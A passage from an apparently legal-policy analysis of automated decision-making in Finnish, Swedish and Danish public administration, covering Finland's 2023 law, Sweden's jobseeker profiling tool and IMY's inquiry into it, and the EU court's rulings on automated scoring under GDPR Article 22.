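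According to the same report, the agency must investigate a case, hear the party and give reasons in the same way whatever technology it uses. That is correct for the final decision, but it leaves the selection unexplained. The agency could partly address this by telling people after a check that a risk profile had selected them and what kind of information the profile used. It could also regularly publish results by group, based on random checks, without revealing how the profile works.

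Riksrevisionen recommended that Försäkringskassan and the other six agencies regularly examine the risk of ethnic discrimination. The agencies were unsure how to do this without breaking the rules on personal data, since comparing outcomes by origin can require data on people's origin. The government responded by instructing the Equality Ombudsman to support them. The inspectorate's 2018 study shows that such a comparison is possible, at least when a supervisory body carries it out.

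## Finland's automated tax decisions and the 2023 law

Försäkringskassan withdrew its fraud model before anyone had ruled on whether it had a legal basis. In Finland, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman considered the legal basis for automated tax decisions and found against the tax authority. Parliament then passed a law that sets out which decisions authorities may automate, what they must publish and which officials are accountable, whereas Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act deals with automated decisions in one section.

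### From complaints to a ruling

Complaints about wrong tax decisions led Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, to examine how the Finnish Tax Administration used automation. The authority had requested more information from some people who filed their returns online. They sent it, but Sakslin found it unclear how the automated procedure had taken their answers into account.

On 20 November 2019, in decision EOAK/3379/2018, she declared the procedure unlawful. According to the Finnish government's bill *RP 145/2022 rd* (2022), she regretted that the authority had introduced automation widely without first examining whether this required legislation.

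The Tax Administration had introduced the procedure through its own internal decisions. Sakslin held that the constitution requires precise rules in an Act of Parliament, including rules on how cases are selected for automated decision and how the algorithms become public. She explained this again in a May 2022 opinion on the draft law (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2022). She wrote that anyone should be able to confirm from public sources that an authority's decision process is lawful.

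She also found that the authority gave insufficient reasons for its tax decisions and fell short in its duty to advise people. In another case that autumn, a deputy ombudsman reprimanded the authority for leaving most calls to its telephone service unanswered, according to a later decision by the parliamentary ombudsman's office, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies. A taxpayer who did not understand an automated decision therefore could not count on reaching anyone who would explain it.

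The authority's internal rules put a "process owner" in charge of planning, developing and monitoring the work nationwide. Sakslin considered this too general to establish who was accountable. If a computer issued an unlawful decision, the rules did not show which official had neglected which duty, so a prosecutor would have had little basis for a case.

The ruling could not change anyone's tax, but other authorities had the same problem. In April 2021, after an inquiry on his own initiative, the Chancellor of Justice found that Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, also lacked a legal basis for its automated benefit decisions. He criticised the employment administration too, after one of its offices automatically issued a statement about unemployment benefit for a person who was not an unemployed jobseeker and did not intend to apply for the benefit.

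### The Constitutional Law Committee's objections

Sakslin agreed with parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution. In 2018 and 2019, the committee examined four bills that would have allowed automated decisions in particular fields, including immigration and patient insurance. It found that none of them defined precisely enough which decisions a computer could make. In its 2019 opinion, the committee asked the government to promptly study whether general legislation was needed and to propose no more rules for single fields in the meantime.

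One Finnish bill would have made an authority's director general personally liable for every automated decision, a solution the Swedish Tax Agency had reached by default. The committee rejected this as artificial because it separated liability from what a person actually does in a case. It wanted a real connection between automated decisions and officials who could answer for them, and warned that the constitution's rules on official accountability would otherwise lose their meaning.

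### What an authority may automate

The resulting law took effect on 1 May 2023. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) added chapter 8 b to the Administrative Procedure Act, and a companion act added detailed duties to the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. Both sets of rules also apply to private bodies, such as insurers, when they perform public administrative tasks.

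Under section 53 e, an authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case assessment, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. For example, a tax official might judge whether a taxpayer's explanation justifies a deduction and enter the answer. The system then combines that answer with the other data and decides the case. If the official draws the whole legal conclusion, the decision is no longer automated.

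Under the government's bill, an authority looking for cases suitable for automated decisions must identify types that recur in essentially the same form and that it would always decide by the same rule. An example is cases where income above a certain amount always meets a legal condition. Where the statute is vague, the authority can rely on its established practice, but it must settle the interpretation in advance.

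A Finnish authority may automate refusals as well as approvals. It may also automate penalties, provided that the law fixes their grounds and size exactly and the breach is easy to prove. It may not automate cases in which one official presents a proposal and another decides, because that procedure requires two accountable people.

### How the law excludes learning systems

Neither act mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence, but every automated decision must be based on "processing rules". The text adopted by Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, defines these as "rules drawn up in advance by a natural person" to govern automatic data processing. According to the bill, this definition excludes machine learning, meaning techniques that work from probabilities instead of rules.

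A fraud model like Försäkringskassan's would not meet the definition, because training sets its weights. A language model would not meet it either. A person can write the instruction to apply the Tax Act, but that instruction does not determine how the model reaches an outcome from the file.

Sakslin supported the exclusion but doubted that the words "processing rules" were enough to achieve it. She suggested requiring rules that were defined in advance and "unchanging", so that no system could modify them without human approval, and asked for a clearer explanation of the term. The final law defines it but does not include the word "unchanging". The law does require a person to write the rules in advance, which addresses most of her concern because a rule rewritten by software no longer comes from a person.

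The exclusion is weaker in the earlier stages of a case. Chapter 8 b governs only the decision that closes the case, and the bill lets authorities organise the investigation and the hearing as they see fit. For example, a language model might read a doctor's certificate and enter "unable to work until 1 June" in a field, and a written rule might then grant a benefit until that date. The rule would meet the definition even though a learning system supplied the decisive fact. The authority must still investigate the case properly and ensure that its data are correct. Whether an official has to read the certificate first probably depends on how much judgement is needed to interpret it.

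### What the person affected learns and can demand

Under section 53 g, the authority must tell the recipient in the decision whether it was automated and where to find the deployment decision, the document in which the authority approved the automation. If other legislation allows the authority to close the case without a formal decision, the authority must still give the person this information, along with the data it used. Unlike other Finnish decisions, an automated decision does not have to name an official who can give further details.

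Under section 53 f, an authority may automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can ask it, free of charge, to review every part of the outcome. Section 53 e prohibits automating the review, so a human must carry it out. Another authority may handle the request if both belong to the same data controller, the body legally responsible for the personal data. Companies do not have this safeguard under chapter 8 b, although other statutes may give them a right to review.

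The review need not be available if the system grants a request that concerns nobody else. Sakslin was not fully convinced by this exception, because she thought a person whose request was granted might still need legal protection. For instance, if an application did not state an amount, the authority could regard the request as granted even though the system had calculated the benefit too low.

The authority must also publish the deployment decision on its website. The decision lists the legal grounds for automating, the supporting documents, the planned starting date, the person who made it and contact details for questions. If the authority changes the process so much that it has to reassess whether automation is lawful, it must make a new deployment decision.

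### Which officials are accountable

The information management act ties accountability to the work of building and supervising the system. An authority must record who is responsible for each duty, and the main duties belong to identifiable people:

- One person approves the documentation of the processing rules and must check that its content is lawful. The documents must show how the process avoids discrimination, how it investigates cases and hears the parties, and how it gives reasons or why it need not.
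- A person responsible for quality assurance makes sure that the system matches the documentation before it starts and after each change.
- A person responsible for quality control monitors the results and handles errors. The authority must correct without delay any error that could affect outcomes, and must record the consequences.

If a rule treats a one-off overtime payment as regular income, the person who approved the rule can be answerable for it without having seen any applications. The Swedish amendment on municipalities places this responsibility on a committee of politicians, while the Finnish law places it closer to the person who made the mistake. However, a Finnish official who checked the rule carefully and still misread the statute may not have committed an offence. The criminal rules on official accountability also cover public employees who are not civil servants, except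 that these employees cannot be sentenced to removal from office.

Sakslin had pressed for clearly defined duties because recent trials had shown that courts might convict nobody when an authority's internal rules left duties vague. She noted that fashionable titles such as "process owner" often made it unclear who was accountable.

The authority must be able to show, for at least five years after each case, which rules the system applied and at which stages a person took part. But it does not have to keep the data the system used. The government dropped that requirement after consultation because it considered that the reasons and the notice to the party gave enough protection. This could be a mistake, because Försäkringskassan's lawyers could not fully review automated decisions when the files lacked such data.

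### Fines, driving permits and company registers

The Legal Register Centre, which collects fines, has published the kind of conditions the law envisages. According to its *Decisions on the use of automation*, the Centre may automatically decide a request for more time to pay if, among other conditions, a private individual with a delivery address in Finland applies online and asks for no more than a year. The grounds must be illness, unemployment or a poor financial situation. A person who is refused can compare their application with these conditions, which is much easier than reading the code of Trelleborg's robot.

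Traficom, the transport and communications agency, similarly says that it automates duties that involve no case-by-case assessment and passes a case to an official if it needs further investigation. It does not use artificial intelligence that learns to make automated decisions, and officials handle all requests for review.

Authorities that were already making automated decisions before May 2023 had 18 months, until November 2024, to comply with the new law. They included the Tax Administration, which states on the Finnish business information service (YTJ) page *Automated decision-making* that it can decide tax matters partly or completely by automation. The law therefore gave the practice Sakslin had criticised a legal basis, provided that the authority documented it and named the people responsible.

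The Finnish Patent and Registration Office, PRH, also publishes its deployment decisions and explains which of its procedures do not need one. Sometimes its system prepares a draft decision, which an officer checks, finalises and issues. PRH says this is not automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### When an officer approves a machine's draft

PRH's statement is consistent with the law. Chapter 8 b applies only if no natural person reviews and approves the decision, and the bill says expressly that officials may use automated support to produce drafts. Neither text distinguishes between a draft from a template and one from a language model.

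Suppose an officer must decide whether a new company name is too similar to an existing one. A language model compares the names, looks up earlier cases and drafts a refusal. The officer reads the application and the earlier cases, agrees with the draft and signs it, so none of the special safeguards for automated decisions applies.

| Requirement | Automated decision | Draft that an officer has reviewed |
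|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the decision rules in advance | Yes | No |
| The authority publishes a deployment decision | Yes | No |
| The recipient learns of the automation | Yes | No |
| Named people are in charge of quality assurance and control | Yes | No |
| The authority can show for five years where people took part | Yes | No |
| Investigation, hearing and reasons under the general rules | Yes | Yes |
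| Accountability | People who approve and monitor the system | The officer who decides |

The officer's accountability is supposed to make up for the missing safeguards, but the officer did not choose the language model, cannot see how it works and may never hear that it makes the same mistake in other officers' cases. Someone would have a legal duty to control the quality of a rule-based system, but chapter 8 b and its companion act do not require anyone to compare the language model's drafts across cases, test a new version before officers use it, or keep the instruction given to the model and its output.

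Under the bill, the officer must review the decision's content and check that it is correct, with the care that the constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act demand. If the officer formally approves a decision without assessing its substance, chapter 8 b still applies. The bill cites similar EU guidance that a controller cannot avoid the data protection rules on automated decisions by adding a person who has no real influence on the result.

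If an officer signs a refusal written by a language model without looking at the application, the decision legally counts as automated. Automated decisions must be based on processing rules, which a language model does not have, so the authority has no right to make the decision that way. Whether a refusal is lawful can therefore depend on what the officer did before signing, even when the letter and signature are identical.

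The law does not require a record that would show whether an officer reviewed the draft or just signed it. The duty to document where people took part covers automated decisions, and an authority that believes its officers review the drafts will not think the duty applies. An applicant who suspects that an officer signed without reviewing would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how many decisions the officer signed that day. The evidence also gives reason to doubt that people review machine output well in practice.

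Sakslin foresaw part of the problem in her opinion for Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, where she warned against artificial arrangements in which officials put their names to a machine's decisions merely so that somebody is formally accountable. She also wrote that public authorities should not adopt decision systems whose operation is hard to explain or whose chain of reasoning nobody can understand. If her standard also applied to drafting, authorities would find it hard to use a language model for the legal assessment, but Chapter 8 b lets them decide whether to use one.

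An inquiry into a municipality's use of AI may produce the first ruling on where the limits are. According to Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026), Humppila has handed tasks of its administrative and technical directors to AI. In September, the deputy ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo opened an inquiry into which tasks these are and who is responsible for decisions the computer makes. She does not suspect misconduct and finds the experiment interesting. In *Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä* (2026), Maaseudun Tulevaisuus expects her conclusion to set an important precedent because other authorities also want to use more AI.

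### Whose interests shaped the law

Legal scholar Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, a researcher with a background in sociology, read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the ministries drafted the law. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* reports their conclusion that the administration had shaped the discussion. The statements focused on good governance and the benefits of automation, mostly from the authorities' point of view, and hardly anyone questioned the project. The researchers thought the project's aim was, in effect, to let authorities keep the automation they already had.

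The bill's account of its drafting partly supports them. In June 2021 the Ministry of Justice held small-group hearings on what authorities could automate and how open they had to be. It invited ministries, authorities, municipalities and private bodies with public tasks, but the list of invitees includes no organisation representing benefit recipients or taxpayers. Kela objected to applying the law to existing systems, and after the consultation the government extended the transition period for the right to review from 12 to 18 months.

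Yet the authorities did not get everything they wanted. The association of Finnish municipalities considered the accountability rules excessive, and some respondents wanted the law to allow AI or to be technology-neutral. The government kept the detailed accountability rules and the exclusion of AI. People affected by automated decisions have clearer rights on paper in Finland than in Sweden, even if few of them had a say in drafting the law.

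The researchers also object that the system relies on people's complaints about wrong decisions for quality control. Someone who does not understand how a computer reached a decision may not realise there is a reason to complain, and people tend to assume that computers are right. The duty to monitor quality should reduce this reliance on complaints, provided that authorities test decisions nobody has complained about.

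### Proposals to allow more automation

Official advice is likely to be the first area where Finland relaxes its rules. The 2023 reform also regulated chatbots, in section 6 a of the Digital Services Act. An authority may use a chatbot for advice if it has checked in advance that the information is correct, tells users that they are communicating with a machine, and lets them contact a person and save the conversation. The advance check is possible when a chatbot selects from approved answers, but a language model composes a new answer each time, so nobody can check it beforehand.

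The government has proposed changing section 6 a of the Digital Services Act. The Ministry of Justice's comment on the draft, *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026), describes the aim as promoting automation and AI in advice. Under the plans in *Automaation lisääminen viranomaisten neuvonnassa* (2025), authorities would have to manage the risks to legal protection and equal treatment, and the government would remove duties it considered unnecessary. The government's bill, *RP 106/2026 rd* (2026), is intended to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that.

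A second draft would let the regional authorities that run health care automate assessments of how urgently patients need treatment. Chapter 8 b does not generally cover public services, which may explain why the government wants separate legislation. Patients would always keep the right to an assessment by a health professional, according to Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026). In July, the council that reviews the quality of draft legislation asked for a fuller analysis of how errors could affect patients' safety and legal protection, and noted that the draft contained no figures for savings or costs. Valtioneuvosto's *Hoidon tarpeen arvioinnin automaatiota koskevan lakiesityksen vaikutusarvioita täydennettävä* (2026) says the impact assessment needs further work before the government submits a bill.

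The business federation EK wants to go further and amend the constitution. Demokraatti's *EK* (2026) reported in October that EK argues the rule on official accountability needlessly restricts AI, and that managers and organisations should bear more of the responsibility. The article says present law bars AI from making even pre-programmed routine decisions on its own. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 law, which allows software to make such decisions and divides responsibility among those who approve and supervise it.

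The obstacle to learning systems is the statutory definition of processing rules. Parliament could change it without amending the constitution, because it is in an ordinary statute. The Constitutional Law Committee would presumably still ask which official answered for the outcome. EK also expects higher productivity, but the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a think tank, concluded in a November report that AI and automated decisions are not a quick way to save money, according to Finér (2026) in *Raportti*.

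The Ministry of Justice has not yet decided whether the use of AI in administrative procedure needs its own legislation. In December 2025, it set up a preliminary study based partly on examples of use from the authorities (Oikeusministeriö, 2025). An interim report is due by the end of 2026, and the ministry will consult on the finished study before deciding whether to draft a law.

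## Profiling of jobseekers in Sweden and the EU rulings on scores

Under Finland's 2023 law, a decision counts as automated if the official who signs it has not assessed its substance. EU data protection law contains a similar test, and in November 2026 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, began examining whether decisions at the Swedish Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen) meet it. The agency uses a statistical tool to assess which jobseekers should join Rusta och matcha ("prepare and match"), a programme in which independent providers help unemployed people find work or start studying. An official makes the referral, but IMY wants to know whether the tool's assessment determines it in practice.

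### Sixteen facts and three outcomes

The tool uses statistical profiling to estimate a jobseeker's prospects from how people with similar characteristics have fared. Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* lists 16 types of data the tool uses, including age, gender, country of birth, municipality, education, work experience, a code for a disability that reduces working capacity, and the time of year when the person registered.

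The tool can classify a jobseeker as too close to the labour market to need the programme, suitable for it, or in need of more support than it offers. A low estimated chance of finding work can therefore help or harm someone who wants a place. If a woman's age lowers her estimate, it gets her into the programme when she would otherwise have been too close to the labour market, but keeps her out when she was already near the lower limit.

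For people it finds suitable, the tool also suggests a level (A, B or C). In its final report to the government on its reformed services, Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) explained that the level determines how much the provider earns. It also affects how much help the jobseeker gets. Providers must offer an individual meeting every other week, lasting 45 minutes at level B and an hour at level C.

The employment service sets the limits between the three outcomes and has changed them, for instance to cope with the pandemic. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the agency's decision letters, Berman adds that the limits are also used to keep enrolment in line with the budget. A jobseeker can therefore go from "suitable" to "too far away" even though nothing in her life has changed.

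Much of the research concerns the first version of the tool, introduced in 2020. It used a neural network, which consists of many linked calculations that even specialists find hard to trace. Developers trained it on 1.1 million profiles of earlier jobseekers to estimate the chance of having a job within six months. The agency then weighed that estimate against how long the person had been unemployed. In April 2023 it switched to a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. The new model includes the time since registration and is meant to estimate what a person's chances would be without any programme.

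### How far officials may depart from the tool

The agency says that the official decides. Its 2023 report describes the tool's result as one part of the basis for the decision and says that the official's overall assessment determines the referral, whether or not the tool recommends it. The agency's website also calls the recommendation "one component of the assessment".

Berman describes stricter rules for the first version. The agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases, and they had to contact a working group to overrule a negative one. In interviews for an earlier evaluation, caseworkers indicated that the group rarely allowed exceptions and that some caseworkers were reluctant to ask. These interviews are the best available evidence of how often officials departed from the tool's recommendations, but they do not provide a rate. It is unclear whether the working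 group still exists.

The change of model in 2023 also suggests that officials relied largely on the tool. When the agency reassessed people who had spent six months in the programme, the new tool produced different results, and a large share of them no longer qualified to continue. The agency gave this as the main reason it had fewer participants than expected. If officials had relied mainly on their own judgement, a new model should have made less difference. But these jobseekers had also been unemployed for six months longer, and their circumstances may have changed. The agency also had less capacity to make decisions that summer.

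Managers may not know how much weight their staff give a recommendation. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a report from Sweden's institute for evaluating labour market policy (IFAU), examined an older assessment tool. Many caseworkers saw little use in it, and those with less experience used it more. Local managers believed that caseworkers relied on the tool more than the caseworkers said they did.

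### What accuracy means here

Critics say the tool is inaccurate, but the agency says the 2023 model performs well compared with its predecessor and similar models in other countries. The agency also found the model's estimates well calibrated, apart from minor deviations. In a well-calibrated model, about 40 percent of the people given a 40 percent chance of finding work do find it. The agency checked this for the whole population and for groups defined by the grounds of discrimination it could identify in its data.

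A well-calibrated tool can still make many wrong predictions about individuals. Suppose the tool gives 1,000 people a 40 percent chance of finding work, and 400 of them do. The estimate is exactly right for the group, but it does not show which 400 will find work. If the programme's limit is above 40 percent, the tool would classify all 1,000 as too far from the labour market, including the 400 who find work.

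Calibration does not guarantee equal treatment either. If employers discriminate against people born abroad, those people have a lower chance of finding work, and a well-calibrated model will reflect this in its scores. In a 2026 audit that included the employment service, Riksrevisionen found signs of ethnic discrimination in several agencies' decisions, though this finding is not specific to the tool.

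In the first version of the programme, among people whom the agency had judged to have similar prospects, older people did worse than younger ones, foreign-born women did worse than foreign-born men, and people with a disability that reduced their working capacity did worse than those without one. The agency considered several explanations, including that the tool might have misjudged some groups' chances and placed them at the wrong level, and that providers might have been better at helping some groups than others.

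Even a perfect forecast of who will find work would not show whom the programme helps. Svenskt Näringsliv (2026), the employers' confederation, summarises a randomised trial from which IFAU concluded that the providers' services cost more than the agency's own without giving jobseekers better results. This result is an average, so some jobseekers may still benefit, but the tool does not estimate which ones.

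### Reasons that name a factor but not a fact

In the letters that Berman analysed, the agency told jobseekers who got a place that it had compared their information with statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market". It then listed four factors that had contributed most, such as unemployment history and city of residence. A program generated this text from a template, and the agency instructed caseworkers not to change it. Jobseekers who were turned down got a written decision only if they asked for one.

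A jobseeker cannot do much with the words "city of residence", because she cannot tell from them which city the agency has on record, or whether living there raised or lowered her estimated chance. Berman contrasts this with a letter from Försäkringskassan that reduced a person's sickness benefit because she had worked 24 hours a week since January. She could object that the hours were wrong, or that they did not show what she was capable of.

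The list of factors could also mislead. The template always put the length of unemployment first, even when other factors had mattered more. The agency ranked the rest with LIME, a method that builds a much simpler model that approximates the real one for similar cases, then uses it to estimate the importance of each factor. The approximation may be poor, and LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction.

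In one of Berman's examples, a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has an estimated 40 percent chance of finding work. The tool classifies him as too near the job market because he has been unemployed for such a short time. His age lowers the estimate, but the letter would list age among the factors behind the assessment, as if it had raised the estimate. An accurate letter would state that he was too near the job market despite his age.

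The agency included registration time in the model in 2023, which removes one source of this confusion but does not ensure that the letters include the decisive facts.

### The ombudsman's criticism of the agency's decisions

The parliamentary ombudsman, known as JO, has repeatedly criticised how the employment service gives reasons. The criticism concerns the service's letters and computer systems generally, not the profiling tool. In 2021, inspectors found poor reasons in decisions to remove people from another programme. The agency had blamed a small text field, which it had since enlarged to 400 characters, according to JO's *Inspektion av Arbetsförmedlingens kontor i Solna den 29–30 mars och i Malmö* (2023). Four years later, caseworkers who removed a jobseeker from the register still had to start their reasons from one of eight preset options. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen kritiseras för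 bristande utformning och motivering av ett beslut om avregistrering* called it unacceptable that the system made it harder for caseworkers to give clear reasons.

The most serious criticism came on 25 June 2026. JO's *Inspektion av Arbetsförmedlingen* (2025) had shown that the agency produced two versions of some decisions. The follow-up, JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt* (2026), found that it had done so for at least 25 years. An older case-handling system produced two versions of every decision, including referrals to labour market programmes. The agency sent one version to the jobseeker and filed the other. The versions could cite different legal provisions, and the agency could not easily retrieve the one it had sent.

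If a jobseeker disputes what the agency told her, anyone investigating the profiling tool may not find the letter she received in the agency's files. For years, the agency had given the ombudsman internal versions of letters without saying that they were internal, and he concluded that some of his earlier statements might have been misleading as a result. IMY would be wise to collect letters from jobseekers too.

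The agency conceded some of the criticism. In another case decided the same day, it told JO that it was unacceptable for its systems to limit how staff carried out their duties under the Administrative Procedure Act. It planned to improve the older system during 2026 and move cases to a newer one, but could not say when the double versions would end.

### The investigation that began in November 2026

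IMY's investigation followed reporting by the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that autumn. According to *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (Kollega, 2026), an article in a union magazine, the newspaper claimed that the agency does not tell jobseekers that the tool has profiled them, that caseworkers do not know how it works, that its accuracy is poor, and that lawyers have resigned in protest. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) adds that lawyers and caseworkers at the agency criticise the tool, which people call "the black box", and that *Aftonbladet* described it as discriminatory.

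Researchers had made some of these points before. In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, de Fine Licht and Berman (2024) found that the neural network was opaque and that the agency's managers did not fully understand how it worked technically. The claim that jobseekers are not told about the profiling needs some qualification, since the agency's website describes it and lists the data. But a jobseeker cannot learn from a general web page that the tool has assessed her, or what the result was.

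IMY announced the investigation on 5 November. According to Kollega, it covers whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether jobseekers have learned how the agency uses their data. IMY planned to send six people to a full-day inspection on 24 November. According to *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026), the agency would have to demonstrate the tool in live use, with technicians, lawyers and managers present to answer questions. IMY would interview caseworkers online over the following weeks.

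No findings had appeared by early December, but interviews were due to continue after the inspection. IMY closed its case on Försäkringskassan's fraud model because the agency had stopped using it. If the employment service withdrew its tool now, this investigation could also end without an answer.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to be spared decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own, for instance by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

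An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception is usually the relevant one for a public authority. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, the authority also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the person's rights.

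Under the EU guidance cited in Finland's bill, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee who has no real influence sign whatever the computer proposes. The court went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), where the computer and the employee belonged to different organisations.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

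In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders almost always refused loan applicants with a poor score.

The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was calculated, and the lender would not know. SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it.

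The gap is narrower in the Swedish case because the same authority runs the tool and makes the referral. Arguably, *SCHUFA* is therefore irrelevant, and the only question is whether the official has real influence. I don't expect this to change the outcome much, because an official who draws strongly on a score will seldom have much influence of their own.

The exception is an official who reads the whole file and still follows the score almost every time. That official has some influence, so the referral might not rest "solely" on automated processing, but under *SCHUFA* the score itself could still count as a decision.

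### Does the Swedish tool decide?

The tool carries out profiling, as the agency acknowledges. It also produces a result about a named person, which is enough to count as a decision in the broad sense the court used, if the other conditions hold.

It is more debatable whether the result affects people significantly. The IFAU trial suggests that, on average, jobseekers lose little if they get the agency's own help instead of a provider's. But someone whom the tool places too close to the labour market may be left with digital self-service, and Article 22 protects the individual regardless of the average effect. Lund reports that Linn Sandmark, a head of unit at IMY, has said the tool is used in cases with a great impact on people's lives. IMY is therefore unlikely to drop the matter for lack of a significant effect.

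The main dispute will be about how strongly officials draw on the result. The court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement between officials and the tool proves little by itself, because officials might have reached the same conclusions without it. A better test is to compare people just above and just below a limit. Suppose the lower limit is a 30 percent chance of finding work, and officials refer 90 percent of those with an estimate of 31 percent but only 10 percent of those with 29 percent. The two groups are almost identical, so the officials' own assessments would be unlikely to explain the difference.

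The agency should be able to make this comparison if it has stored the estimates and the outcomes. IMY's demonstration and interviews could establish other facts that matter:

| Fact to establish | Suggests that the tool decides | Suggests that the official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals just above and below a limit | A sharp difference | Little difference |
| Overruling a negative result | Needs another unit's approval, which is rare | The official can do it alone, and does |
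| Information the official considers | Mainly the result and the list of factors | The whole file and what the jobseeker says |
| Notes in the file | Standard text | Facts that the tool did not have |
| Level A, B or C | Officials accept it unchanged | Officials assess it separately |

The answers may differ between outcomes. If officials judge for themselves whether to refer someone but let the tool set the level, the level could be an automated decision even though the referral is not.

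Gothenburg won its school placement case partly by calling its program a support tool, because the court required the parent to prove otherwise. The employment service is in a weaker position because the GDPR requires an authority to be able to show that it follows the rules, and IMY can demand the evidence.

If the tool does decide, the agency could still rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act allows automated decisions, and the Act's rules on hearing the party and giving reasons could serve as safeguards. But the agency would then have to abandon its position that the official decides. It would also have to show that it follows those rules in practice, which JO's criticism of its letters would make harder.

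The disability code could be a greater obstacle, because it is information about health. The agency's web page cites public interest and the exercise of official authority as its legal bases for profiling. These bases can justify ordinary processing, but an automated decision based on health data must also meet the stricter conditions in Article 22. Country of birth might raise the same problem if it reveals a person's ethnic origin.

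If IMY instead finds that officials really make the decisions, Article 22 does not apply, but the agency must still show IMY that it needs all 16 types of data and that it informs jobseekers properly. The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not depend on this finding.

### What a jobseeker could demand to know

When Article 22 applies, the organisation must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 15 also entitles them to this information on request. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

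A mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet rated her unlikely to pay. She asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian data protection authority and a court sided with her, but she did not get a satisfactory explanation, and the dispute over enforcing the decision reached the EU court.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

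Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. A public authority that built its own tool would find it harder to claim a trade secret, although it might argue that jobseekers could manipulate the result, for instance by changing the occupations they say they want.

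Neither the web page nor the letters Berman studied would meet this standard. The web page lists the same 16 types of data for everyone. The letters named four factors but didn't give their values, which way each one counted, or the limits between outcomes. To take an invented example, a sufficient explanation might tell a jobseeker that the tool placed her too far from the labour market, mainly because she had been registered for 26 months and had not finished upper secondary school. It might add that with 18 months' registration, the tool would have classed her as suitable. She could check these details against her own records.

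Berman suggests giving jobseekers a score for their need for support, along with the range that qualifies for the programme, and letting them change the data to see how the result changes. He considers such a function technically trivial. It would show only how the model behaves, so a jobseeker who learns that the tool would rate her higher in Stockholm cannot conclude that moving there would get her a job.

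If the tool does not decide, the jobseeker cannot rely on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in this way. She can still ask for her personal data, and section 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the official to state the decisive circumstances. An official who cannot explain why the tool placed her too far from the labour market would need other reasons for turning her down.

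## Denmark's legal requirements for IT systems and a test for machine drafts

Under EU data protection law, how much information a jobseeker can demand depends on whether the tool or the official makes the decision. This distinction matters less in Danish administrative law. The parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) explained in a note on IT cases that the ordinary rules still apply when a computer replaces paper.

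### Requirements from the start

In 2005, the Danish parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) wrote to two ministries and the association of municipalities because authorities had trouble following procedural rules when they introduced new IT, according to a Ministry of Justice report (Justitsministeriet, 2020). The next ombudsman kept finding the same problem, and in May 2014 he asked the Ministry of Finance how it planned to prevent this. He closed the case in June 2016, after learning that the Ministry of Justice was preparing new guidance.

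An authority should go through the whole procedure before it orders the software. Justitsministeriet notes the ombudsman's warning that repairing a system afterwards is costly and difficult. A caseworker can add a missing sentence to a standard letter, but a program can send only what its template allows. If the program will fetch income data from a register, for instance, it may need to pause and let the person comment. If the decision involves discretion, the letter needs space for the considerations that determined it.

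Each authority is responsible for making its own IT meet these requirements, as Folketingets Ombudsmand stated in 2022, so it cannot simply blame the supplier. Outside supervision can be limited. According to the same statement, the ombudsman read material about a case-handling system called WorkZone Client and saw no reason to investigate further, but he did not test whether the system followed the rules in practice.

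### Debt collection and missing reasons

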